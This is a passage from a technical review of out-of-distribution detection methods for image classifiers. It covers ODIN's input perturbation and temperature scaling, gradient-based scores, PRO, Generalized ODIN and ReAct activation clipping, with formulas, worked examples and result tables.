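Liang and colleagues found that a larger $\varepsilon$ made detection worse, and they suggest this is probably because the higher-order terms of the expansion are no longer negligible. In a ReLU network, the logits are linear within each region of the input space, so $U_1$ rises by exactly $\varepsilon$ times its gradient norm as long as the step stays within one region and the top class stays the same. Once the step crosses into another region, the gradient changes and its signs may no longer match those computed at the original image, so the original gradient no longer determines how much $U_1$ rises.

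A large step could do harm even if the approximation were exact. Suppose an ID image has $U_1 = 9$ and a gradient norm of 700, and an OOD image has $U_1 = 4$ and a norm of 1500. At $\varepsilon = 0.0012$, $U_1$ rises to 9.8 for the ID image and 5.8 for the OOD image, so the ID image still ranks higher. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the values would be 16 and 19, and the order would reverse. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the gradient norm outweighs the original $U_1$, and a few OOD images with unusually large gradients can overtake ID images that the detector had correctly ranked above them.

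Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, chose $\varepsilon$ by maximising the average score of perturbed ID images, without using OOD images. They argue that a step that greatly raises ID scores should be enough to separate the two groups. This assumes Liang and colleagues' premise that the step raises ID scores more than OOD scores. Under the first-order approximation, the score keeps rising with $\varepsilon$, so any maximum the search finds must come from the breakdown of that approximation.

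### Gradients with respect to the weights

A detector can also use gradients directly instead of using them to change the image. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) does this with a score called GradNorm. The method computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the predicted probabilities, then takes the gradient of this divergence with respect to the network's weights rather than the image's pixels. The score is the L1 norm of that gradient, and a larger norm indicates an image more like the training data.

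On a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet-1K, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.70 per cent over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, compared with 71.03 per cent for the energy score, 72.99 for ODIN and 76.96 for the softmax score. ODIN was run without perturbation because Huang and colleagues found that perturbation did not improve detection on ImageNet, so they set $\varepsilon$ to zero. This is evidence against assuming that the gradient advantage measured on CIFAR-10 also holds for larger images and more classes.

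GradNorm worked best with the weights of the last layer alone. Using all the weights raised its FPR95 to 69.35 per cent. For the last layer, the gradient norm also has a simple closed form, where $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $p_k$ the predicted probability of class $k$:

$$S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\lVert h(x) \rVert_1 \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \frac{1}{N} - p_k \right|$$

The first factor is the sum of the penultimate activations, if none is negative. The second is zero when all classes are equally likely and, with many classes, close to 2 when one class has nearly all the probability. Both factors can be computed from a single forward pass, so GradNorm doesn't require computing a gradient. The factors had FPR95s of 71.00 and 73.18 per cent when used alone, and multiplying them reduced this to 54.70 per cent.

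Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) took this as their starting point in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* They tested seven gradient-based scores on the six possible ID-OOD pairs of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and compared them with two scores that use only the predicted probabilities. GradNorm on the last layer had a mean AUROC of 90.6 per cent, and the best gradient-based score 92.6. The second factor of GradNorm on its own reached 93.5. The gradients therefore brought no visible advantage in this experiment. It does not establish that the simpler scores are better, because the differences between the best scores are small compared with their variation across the six pairs (the standard deviation was often 5 points or more).

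The result on ImageNet is more convincing. Using the same kind of network as Huang and colleagues, Igoe and colleagues multiplied the feature norm by the energy score and got an average AUROC of 87.9 per cent, against 86.4 for GradNorm, with better results on all four OOD sets. A different norm of the features raised the average to 91.7 per cent, but they chose that norm using the test data and acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

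Igoe and colleagues also tested a common explanation for gradient-based scores, that an unfamiliar image produces large weight gradients because the network would have to learn new features to fit it. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more useful than those from the last layer, since most of the network extracts features. They designed a score that also included one training image per class, so that changing the output for the test image alone would not be enough. Its mean AUROC was 92.5 per cent with last-layer gradients and 78.7 per cent with gradients from the whole network.

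These results do not directly refute ODIN, because Igoe and colleagues did not test gradients with respect to the input. The last-layer gradient reduces to features and probabilities because the last layer is a single multiplication. The input gradient passes through every layer and depends on how the features respond to each pixel, so two images can have the same features, and hence the same logits, but different input gradients. Igoe and colleagues do show that a gradient-based score can work well for reasons that have little to do with gradients. A fair test of ODIN's perturbation must therefore compare it with the best score available without a backward pass, and the comparison at equal softmax scores is only a first step.

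Another result from Huang and colleagues seems to conflict with ODIN's premise more directly. When they replaced the uniform target with the predicted class, and so used the same log softmax score as ODIN, the gradient norm was smaller for ID images than for OOD images. But they took the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, at $T = 1$, and did not match the images by score. In that setting, the norm equals

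$$2\,\lVert h(x) \rVert_1\,(1 - p_{\hat{y}})$$

The network is usually more confident on ID images, so the factor $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$ makes their gradient norms small. Among images with the same confidence, only the feature norm still varies, and Huang and colleagues found that it is generally larger for ID images, so both findings can be true of the same network.

### Perturbation in the opposite direction

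Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reverse ODIN's step. They argue that raising the score makes near-OOD images falsely confident while leaving ID images, which are already confident, almost unchanged. Their method, PRO, lowers the score instead, on the premise that OOD confidence is more fragile. For an existing score $S$, it looks for the lowest value near the image:

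$$S^{*}(x) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} S(x + \delta)$$

The condition under the minimum means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In practice, PRO takes $K$ steps against the sign of the gradient, recomputes the gradient after each one, and keeps the lowest score it encounters, including that of the original image. This requires $K$ backward passes and $K$ extra forward passes. Each step can change a pixel value by $\varepsilon$, so after several steps the value can be further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.

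Chen and colleagues expect PRO to work especially well on adversarially trained networks, which learn to classify images correctly even after a worst-case perturbation. They prove that if the average training loss under such perturbations is below $\mathcal{E}$, the average softmax score of perturbed ID images stays above $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$. For example, a loss below 0.5 guarantees an average score above 0.606. The proof does not bound OOD scores, but Chen and colleagues measured that after one step on a robust CIFAR-10 network, softmax scores fell further for OOD images than for ID images.

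A larger fall in the softmax score for OOD images than for ID images does not necessarily improve the ranking, however. Suppose an ID image scores 0.999 and an OOD image scores 0.900, each with a single relevant rival class. Their logit gaps are 6.9 and 2.2. If the gradient norms of these gaps are 1500 and 500, as in the earlier example, a reversed step of 0.0012 lowers the gaps to 5.1 and 1.6. The softmax scores fall to 0.994 and 0.832, so the OOD score loses almost 14 times as much, yet the two logit gaps are now closer together. The ID image looks robust only because the softmax function compresses differences near 1; its logit gap shrank three times as much as the OOD image's. Whether PRO improves the ranking can therefore be judged only from detection results.

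The table gives averages over the six OpenOOD test sets for CIFAR-10. Generalised entropy is computed from several predicted probabilities instead of only the largest. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from a test image's features to those of training images. FPR95 follows OpenOOD's convention of treating OOD images as the positive class.

| Score | Standard network: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | Robust network: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
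|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 37.21 / 89.83 | 32.85 / 91.63 |
| Softmax with PRO | 31.38 / 90.06 | 26.36 / 91.62 |
| Generalised entropy | 41.04 / 90.30 | 42.85 / 92.14 |
| Generalised entropy with PRO | 29.60 / 91.79 | 19.82 / 95.00 |
| Energy | 48.24 / 90.00 | 49.96 / 91.39 |
| ODIN | 63.81 / 86.26 | 68.73 / 78.77 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.52 / 92.19 | 30.04 / 93.27 |

For the softmax score, PRO lowers FPR95 by about 6 points on both networks but hardly changes AUROC, so the improvement is mostly among the high-scoring images near the FPR95 threshold. For generalised entropy, PRO improves both measures, and its results on the robust network are the best in the table. On the standard network, the nearest-neighbour score is still slightly better.

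PRO helps most with near-OOD images. On the robust network, the average FPR95 over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet was 39.8 per cent for the softmax score and 25.8 for generalised entropy with PRO. On MNIST's handwritten digits, PRO made detection worse with the standard network, raising the FPR95 of the softmax score from 23.64 to 28.73 per cent. ODIN had the highest AUROC on MNIST with that network, at 95.24 per cent, but it was worse than the softmax score on each of the other five sets.

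ODIN changes the temperature as well as perturbing the input, so its poor average alone does not show that the perturbation points the wrong way. The energy score, which involves no perturbation, also has a much higher FPR95 than the softmax score here, but its AUROC is about the same. ODIN's AUROC is almost 13 points lower than the softmax score's on the robust network, and the perturbation is the likelier cause of that loss. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that ID confidence has no room to rise, fits $T = 1$ better than the $T = 1000$ that Liang and colleagues mostly used, because at that temperature every CIFAR-10 score is close to 10 per cent.

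The two accounts conflict if each is meant as a general rule. In the first example, a reversed step would move the tied images from $U_1 = 5$ to 3.2 and 4.4, ranking the OOD image higher. For a small step on one network with one score, if one direction separates a tied pair correctly, the opposite direction separates it wrongly. But the measurements come from different settings. Liang and colleagues studied a DenseNet, a single step, and OOD sets made up largely of cropped or shrunken photographs and noise. Chen and colleagues used other networks and scores, repeated steps, and test sets that include near-OOD images. With repeated steps, the lowest score depends on both the gradient's norm at the original image and how the gradient changes along the way. PRO's results therefore don't contradict the earlier measurements, but they show that ID images do not always respond more strongly. The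 right direction has to be measured for each network, score and type of OOD image. AdaSCALE, a later method, also perturbs the image, but uses the response to decide how to rescale activations.

### Perturbation for detection in earlier layers

Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, kept ODIN's perturbation direction but deliberately chose settings that ruin the softmax score. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 on skin images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and tested it on two kinds of OOD images. The first kind showed two diseases left out of training, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, photographed in the same way. The second came from SD-198, a collection of images taken mostly with digital cameras and mobile phones under varying lighting.

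Their detector examines activations throughout the network. For each unit in a layer, it computes how unusual the activation is compared with those of familiar images. It then uses subset scanning to find the group of units that together look most anomalous, and takes the result as the layer's score. Before scanning, they perturb both the familiar images and the test image. Their variant ODIN-low uses $T = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, settings that reduced the AUROC of the softmax score to 50 per cent, or chance. This $\varepsilon$ is a thousand times the 0.0002 they used for ordinary ODIN on the unknown diseases.

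| Detector | Cameras and phones (SD-198) | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 74.4 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| ODIN | 74.5 | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Scanning of first layer, no perturbation | 41.6 | 50.9 | 62.5 |
| Scanning of first layer, ODIN-low | 85.4 | 47.6 | 39.8 |
| Scanning of eight layers, ODIN-low | 91.0 | 47.6 | 40.4 |

The numbers are AUROCs in per cent. For SD-198, ODIN-low more than doubled the AUROC of the first layer, and summing the scores of eight layers raised it to 91.0. For the unknown diseases, the same detector was worse than chance. The difference makes sense if the first layers respond mainly to properties such as colour, lighting and noise, which vary with the camera but change little when a new disease is photographed with the same equipment. Kim and colleagues suggest that the perturbation also blurs the features that distinguish one disease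 from another.

These results do not contradict ODIN's account. The step is far too large for the first-order formula to apply, and the softmax score's fall to chance is expected, given that Liang and colleagues warn about large steps. The benefit appears in a different score, computed from different layers. It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the gradient, because random noise of the same size might change the early activations in a similar way. Only a direct comparison could rule that out. The ODIN result for SD-198 does not test perturbation either, because tuning on the other dataset had set $\varepsilon$ to zero.

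Kim and colleagues also divided the OOD images by estimated skin tone. In SD-198, the eight-layer detector reached an AUROC of 92.3 per cent for dark skin and 89.3 for light skin. They suspect that the shortage of dark skin in the training data makes the detector more likely to flag these images as OOD, whatever the disease. If so, it would also reject more images of dark-skinned patients whose diseases the classifier was trained on, but checking this would require dividing the ID images by skin tone too. For the unknown diseases, the dark-skin groups contained only 10 and 9 images, too few to support a conclusion.

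## ODIN's results and their dependence on tuning

Liang and colleagues tested the complete method in 2017 on classifiers of small photographs. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet and WRN-28-10, a 28-layer Wide ResNet whose layers are ten times as wide as a standard ResNet's. The table compares FPR95, in per cent, for the softmax score and ODIN.

| OOD set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 |
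|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 → 3.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 82.7 → 57.3 |
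| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 | 99.2 → 1.0 |

ODIN lowered FPR95 in every cell of the paper's results table, but the headline drop from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent, on a DenseNet, is one of its best results. With ODIN, WRN-28-10 still accepted 23.4 per cent of the same out-of-distribution images, and a narrower 40-layer Wide ResNet accepted 36.7 per cent. Classification accuracy does not explain the difference, because all three networks label between 95 and 97 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the DenseNet is the least accurate.

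Liang and colleagues write that performance improved for every architecture and dataset pair, but AUPR-In sometimes fell. This metric averages precision, the share of accepted images that are ID, over all thresholds. With WRN-28-10 and CIFAR-10, it fell from 89.7 to 89.0 per cent on shrunk Tiny ImageNet and from 91.7 to 91.2 per cent on iSUN, although FPR95 improved by about 20 points on both. ODIN probably moved some OOD images to the top of the ranking while pushing many others below the FPR95 threshold. A system that accepts only its highest-scoring images might therefore gain nothing from ODIN.

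The classifier is wrong more often on the ID images that ODIN rejects than on those ODIN accepts. At a threshold that accepted 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet correctly labelled up to 98.5 per cent of the accepted images but only about 82 per cent of the rejected ones. This is useful in practice, but it also means that the score still reflects both how hard an image is to classify and how unfamiliar it is.

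ODIN helped much less when the OOD images came from the same source as the training images. With 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes as ID and the other 20 as OOD, FPR95 fell from 84.1 to 81.1 per cent on the DenseNet and from 80.4 to 78.3 on WRN-28-10. With a DenseNet trained on all of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it fell from 81.8 to 81.4.

Liang and colleagues compared these results with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance computed directly from the images. The distance from the 80 classes used to train the DenseNet was 0.057 for the 20 held-out classes, about 0.1 for the shrunk photographs and at least 0.4 for the cropped ones. ODIN's FPR95 was 81.1 per cent on the held-out classes, 46 to 50 per cent on the shrunk photographs and 21 to 23 per cent on the cropped ones. Image preparation had a large effect, since FPR95 on the same Tiny ImageNet photographs was 22.7 per cent when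 they were cropped and 46.3 per cent when they were shrunk.

### The contributions of temperature and perturbation

For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues used a parameter search to select $T = 1000$ for every OOD set, with $\varepsilon = 0$ for the cropped LSUN images and $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ for all the others. They then tested both values of $\varepsilon$ on every set, which shows the perturbation's effect at a fixed temperature.

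| OOD set | Softmax score | $T=1000$, $\varepsilon=0$ | $T=1000$, $\varepsilon=0.0014$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

Temperature scaling alone achieved 78 to 92 per cent of the total reduction in FPR95 on the four sets where perturbation helped. Adding perturbation roughly halved the remaining errors on the shrunk photographs, but undid part of the improvement on the cropped LSUN images.

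Temperature scaling also accounts for most of the difference between the two architectures. On WRN-28-10, it lowered FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet only from 38.9 to 27.1 per cent, and perturbation then lowered it to 23.4 per cent. Temperature scaling achieved between 54 and 76 per cent of the total reduction in FPR95 on the same four sets with this network.

These shares apply only when the perturbation is added second. In some cases the search selected $T = 1$, so the whole improvement came from perturbation. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, for example, perturbation alone lowered FPR95 on Gaussian noise from 95.4 to 0.2 per cent. Perturbation alone also produced the three-point improvement on the 20 held-out classes. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the search selected no perturbation, and temperature alone lowered FPR95 on letters in various typefaces from 10.3 to 8.7 per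 cent.

### Tuning on images from the test sets

For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images to tune ODIN. They tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 evenly spaced step sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on those images. They then tested ODIN on the dataset's remaining images. Some published settings for the Wide ResNets, such as $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, are not on this grid, so part of the search must have been finer.

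Each number in the first table therefore comes from a detector tuned for the one kind of OOD image it was tested on. A deployed detector must use a single setting for inputs that nobody has seen yet. Liang and colleagues say the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant. They tested this by tuning ODIN on one OOD set and measuring its performance on the others.

On CIFAR-10, ODIN did at least as well as the softmax score on every test set, whichever set it was tuned on, and clearly better on all the sets of photographs. Even tuning on random noise, which anyone can generate, led to the same DenseNet setting as tuning on most of the photograph sets. But the choice of tuning set still affected the size of the improvement. Tuning on cropped instead of shrunk LSUN images raised FPR95 on the shrunk ones from 4.8 to 10.4 per cent with the DenseNet, and from 17.6 to 25.6 per cent with WRN-28-10.

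The test did not cover the networks whose best settings varied most between tuning sets. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on noise gave $T = 1$, while tuning on photographs gave $T = 1000$. For the DenseNet trained on 80 classes, the best step size was 0.0036 for the cropped LSUN images and 0.0002 for the held-out classes. Someone who tuned that detector on LSUN could therefore choose a step 18 times the best size for new classes similar to the training ones.

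Hsu and colleagues object that the space of possible OOD images is too large to cover, so any set chosen for tuning can bias the detector. They also cite Shafaei, Schmidt and Little's comparison of 15 detectors, in which ODIN still beat several popular alternatives under a less biased protocol.

### Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues' answer, Generalized ODIN, has two parts that can be used separately. The first is the rule described earlier for choosing the step size from ID images alone, without class labels. They try six step sizes from 0.0025 to 0.08, so they always apply some perturbation. For ordinary ODIN, they fix $T$ at 1000.

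The second part replaces the fixed temperature with a divisor that the network learns to compute for each image. It requires training the classifier with a modified last layer, so the full method is no longer post-hoc. The logit for class $i$ becomes

$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

Here $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the penultimate activations. In the most robust version, the class score $h_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between those activations and a learned vector for class $i$, so it lies between −1 and 1. Training uses the ordinary classification loss. To detect OOD images, the method discards the divisor $g(x)$ and uses the largest $h_i(x)$ as the score.

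Suppose one image has a top similarity of 0.9 and a divisor of 0.09, and another has 0.3 and 0.03. Both have a top logit of 10. If their other logits also match, the two images have the same softmax score, but their detection scores, which are their top similarities, are 0.9 and 0.3.

The idea comes from the rule for conditional probability. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a class given that the image is ID, which equals

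$$p(y \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}$$

If an image has a 10 per cent chance of being ID and a 9 per cent chance of being an ID dog, the classifier's confidence in "dog" is 9/10, or 90 per cent. Hsu and colleagues hope that $h_i$ will behave like the numerator and $g$ like the denominator. They argue that when training cannot easily raise $h_i$ for an unusual image, it lowers $g$ instead, but they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed.

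The paper's measurements contradict this reading of $g$ in at least one case. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, without perturbation, the largest cosine similarity had an AUROC between 91.6 and 93.6 per cent on six sets of OOD images. The divisor from the same network had an AUROC between 35.6 and 54.3 per cent, which is close to chance or worse. Training without a divisor lowered the AUROC of the similarities to between 60.0 and 64.6 per cent, but this is a weak control. With 100 classes and logits between −1 and 1, no class can get a probability above about 7 per cent, so the network cannot fit its training labels confidently. A small constant divisor would be a fairer comparison and would show whether the divisor needs to vary from image to image.

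The next table shows Hsu and colleagues' results as FPR95 / AUROC in per cent, averaged over six OOD sets: the cropped and shrunk versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, plus iSUN and SVHN. None of the methods used OOD images for tuning.

| Network and ID set | Softmax score | ODIN, tuned on ID images | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.3 / 91.9 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 5.0 / 99.0 |
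| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 46.9 / 89.8 | 47.0 / 79.8 | 13.5 / 97.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.6 / 77.9 | 45.7 / 90.3 | 13.4 / 97.4 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 80.1 / 76.6 | 59.1 / 83.9 | 29.7 / 95.0 |

Generalized ODIN was far better than the softmax score on all four networks. It lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.1 points with the DenseNet and 2.7 with the ResNet-34, and by almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Hsu and colleagues also describe ordinary ODIN with their tuning as significantly better than the softmax score, which is true on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. There, its AUROC was lower than the softmax score's with both networks, and with the ResNet-34 on SVHN it was 63.9 per cent, compared with 87.7 for the softmax score. Too large a perturbation step could be the cause. The smallest value on their grid exceeds the 0.0014 that Liang and colleagues mostly used for the CIFAR-10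 DenseNet, if both papers measure pixel values on the same scale.

ODIN's results also varied greatly between training runs. When Hsu and colleagues trained three DenseNets on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe, the FPR95 on shrunk LSUN images had a standard deviation of 18 points for ODIN and 3.6 for the softmax score.

This variation makes it hard to say how much tuning on OOD images helped. For comparison, Hsu and colleagues copied results for the original, OOD-tuned ODIN from another paper that used the same architecture. On shrunk LSUN with CIFAR-10 as ID, FPR95 was 3.8 per cent with OOD tuning and 40.8 without. With CIFAR-100 as ID, it was 58.8 with tuning and 36.0 without. Tuning on the right kind of image should not make a detector that much worse, so differences between the trained networks must also have contributed.

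### New classes and new styles

Hsu and colleagues then used DomainNet, which shows 345 classes as photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings, to separate changes in content from changes in style. They trained a ResNet-34 on the photographs of 173 classes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for distinguishing those photographs from other images.

| Test images | Softmax score | ODIN, tuned on ID images | Generalized ODIN |
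|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Sketches, known classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| Quick drawings, known classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick drawings, new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 |

Both versions of ODIN were worse than the softmax score at recognising new classes in photographs. They were much better at recognising drawings, but they flagged drawings of known classes almost as reliably as drawings of new ones. Flagging a known class is a false alarm for a detector meant to reject unknown classes. The small improvement on the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes fits the same pattern. Generalized ODIN's large advantage on CIFAR did not carry over to new classes here.

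### Training instead of tuning

*Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reduced the need for ODIN's processing by changing the training loss. An added term pushes the classifier towards predicting equal probabilities for all classes on OOD images. Because real OOD images may not be available, a second network learns to generate images near the edge of the training distribution.

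Training a 13-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 reduced the softmax score's FPR95 on LSUN from 86.0 to 60.9 per cent. The softmax score on classifiers trained this way typically outperformed ODIN on ordinary classifiers, and adding ODIN improved the results further.

When Lee and colleagues used real OOD images for the extra term instead, the results depended heavily on which images they chose. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD example raised the softmax score's AUROC on SVHN from 71.0 to 99.9 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, the same training lowered the AUROC from 59.2 to 52.1 per cent for the softmax score and from 69.1 to 65.6 per cent for ODIN. The network had learned to make less confident predictions on SVHN's house numbers, but this did not carry over to other unfamiliar images.

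### ODIN on ImageNet and in later evaluations

By 2021, the energy score gave much of ODIN's benefit without a temperature, a step size or a backward pass. Sun and colleagues compared the scores on four networks. The entries are FPR95 / AUROC in per cent, averaged over the usual four OOD datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR.

| Network and ID set | Softmax score | ODIN | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
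| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 66.95 / 81.99 | 56.48 / 85.41 | 58.41 / 86.17 |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet-1K | 73.51 / 79.00 | 54.20 / 85.81 | 62.39 / 84.91 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 56.71 / 91.17 | 31.10 / 93.79 | 35.60 / 93.57 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.72 / 76.83 | 66.21 / 82.88 | 71.93 / 82.82 |

ODIN had the lowest FPR95 on all four networks, but its AUROC was always within a point of the energy score's. On the ResNet-50, it still accepted more than half of the OOD images, compared with 4.3 per cent in the headline result. Its FPR95 on that network was lower than the energy score's on iNaturalist and Textures, but higher on SUN and Places. Clipping the activations before computing the energy score reduced the ResNet-50's average FPR95 to 31.43 per cent.

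In Chen and colleagues' 2025 comparison on the OpenOOD sets for CIFAR-10, ODIN's average AUROC on a standard network was 3.6 points lower than the softmax score's, whereas Sun and colleagues had found it 2.6 points higher. Sun and colleagues' six test sets included cropped and shrunk scenes, which OpenOOD replaces with harder near-OOD images and handwritten digits. This change probably explains part of the reversal, but Chen and colleagues also found ODIN behind the softmax score on SVHN, Textures and Places365, which both evaluations include. On this evidence, ODIN does not reliably improve on the softmax score it was designed to replace, at least on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the energy score ranks images about as well as ODIN with a third of the computation.

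## Activation clipping in ReAct

ReAct, short for rectified activations, usually keeps the energy score but changes the activations used to compute it. Sun and colleagues motivated the method by studying a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaging each penultimate unit's activation over many images. With ImageNet images, the average and spread were nearly the same for every unit. With the plant photographs of iNaturalist, the averages varied widely, and some units had sharp positive peaks. SUN, Places and Textures also produced a long tail of units with high averages.

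Large activations can raise a logit by themselves, so ReAct caps them. Sun and colleagues attribute these activations largely to batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data.

The averages do not show how strongly a single image activates each unit. ImageNet's 1,000 classes activate different units, so their peaks largely even out in the average. iNaturalist contains only plants, which probably activate many of the same units. A set of only dog photographs from ImageNet might also have peaks in its average. A more direct test is whether clipping lowers the scores of individual OOD images more than those of ID images.

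### The operation

ReAct replaces every penultimate activation above a threshold $c$ by $c$ and leaves the others unchanged:

$$\bar{h}(x) = \min(h(x),\, c)$$

The minimum applies to each entry of the feature vector separately, with the same $c$ for all units. The last layer then computes new logits with its original weights,

$$f^{\text{ReAct}}(x) = W^\top \bar{h}(x) + b$$

and the detector computes the energy score, or another score, from these logits. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.react*, part of a software library of detectors, the change amounts to one line that clips the features before they enter the last layer.

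Take a classifier with three penultimate units, the classes dog, cat and horse, and no added constants. Its weights, with one row per class and one column per unit, are

$$W^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows a photograph of a dog and a close-up of woven cloth, with $c = 1$.

| Image | Activations | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Energy score |
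|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, original | (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) | (5.2, 3.8, 1.2) | 5.4 |
| Dog, clipped | (1.0, 1.0, 0.8) | (4.8, 3.6, 1.0) | 5.1 |
| Cloth, original | (2.5, 0.8, 0) | (6.6, 3.3, 2.5) | 6.7 |
| Cloth, clipped | (1.0, 0.8, 0) | (3.6, 1.8, 1.0) | 3.8 |

Without clipping, the cloth scores as more familiar than the dog photograph. The first unit contributes 5.0 of the 6.6 in the cloth's dog logit. Clipping reduces that unit's activation by 1.5, which lowers the cloth's dog logit by 3.0 and its other two logits by 1.5 each. The dog photograph's score comes from several moderate activations, so it drops by only 0.3, and the photograph now ranks first.

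Clipping would also lower the score of a familiar image that relied on one very large activation. It can raise a logit too, because reducing an activation with a negative weight makes its negative contribution smaller. Whether ReAct helps therefore depends on both the network's activations and its weights.

### Results on ImageNet

In 2021, Sun and colleagues tested ReAct with the energy score on the ResNet-50 and on MobileNet-v2, a smaller network for mobile devices. The table gives FPR95 in per cent before and after clipping.

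| OOD set | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 → 20.38 | 59.50 → 42.40 |
| SUN | 59.26 → 24.20 | 62.65 → 47.69 |
| Places | 64.92 → 33.85 | 69.37 → 51.56 |
| Textures | 53.72 → 47.30 | 58.05 → 38.42 |
| Average | 58.41 → 31.43 | 62.39 → 45.02 |

Average AUROC rose from 86.17 to 92.95 per cent on ResNet-50 and from 84.91 to 89.47 per cent on MobileNet-v2. On ResNet-50, FPR95 fell by more than 30 points on the plant and scene datasets but by only 6 on Textures. On MobileNet-v2, Textures improved the most.

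The paper's abstract reports a 25.05 per cent reduction in FPR95 compared with the previous best method. The reduction is in percentage points and is measured against ODIN, which had an average FPR95 of 56.48 per cent on the ResNet-50. ReAct therefore accepted 44 per cent fewer OOD images than ODIN. Comparing ReAct with the energy score isolates the effect of clipping, and here the reduction was 26.98 points. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), gives 25.05 as the reduction relative to the energy score in one passage and relative to ODIN in another. On MobileNet-v2, ReAct's FPR95 was 9.18 points lower than ODIN's.

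Some images in Places show an ImageNet class but are labelled as out-of-distribution, which makes ReAct's result there look better than it is. If these images are as common in the whole set as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sample, ReAct rejected at least 43 per cent of them.

### Choosing the threshold

Sun and colleagues set $c$ to a percentile $p$ of the activations that ID images produce. They pool the activations of all units over all training images and take a single percentile, as *GEN* (2023) explains. At $p = 90$, 90% of ID activations lie below $c$, so clipping affects about 205 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 penultimate units in an average ID image. The next table shows the effect of $p on that network, averaged over the four OOD sets. The accuracy is what the classifier would achieve if it used the clipped logits to assign labels.

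| Percentile $p$ | Threshold $c$ | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

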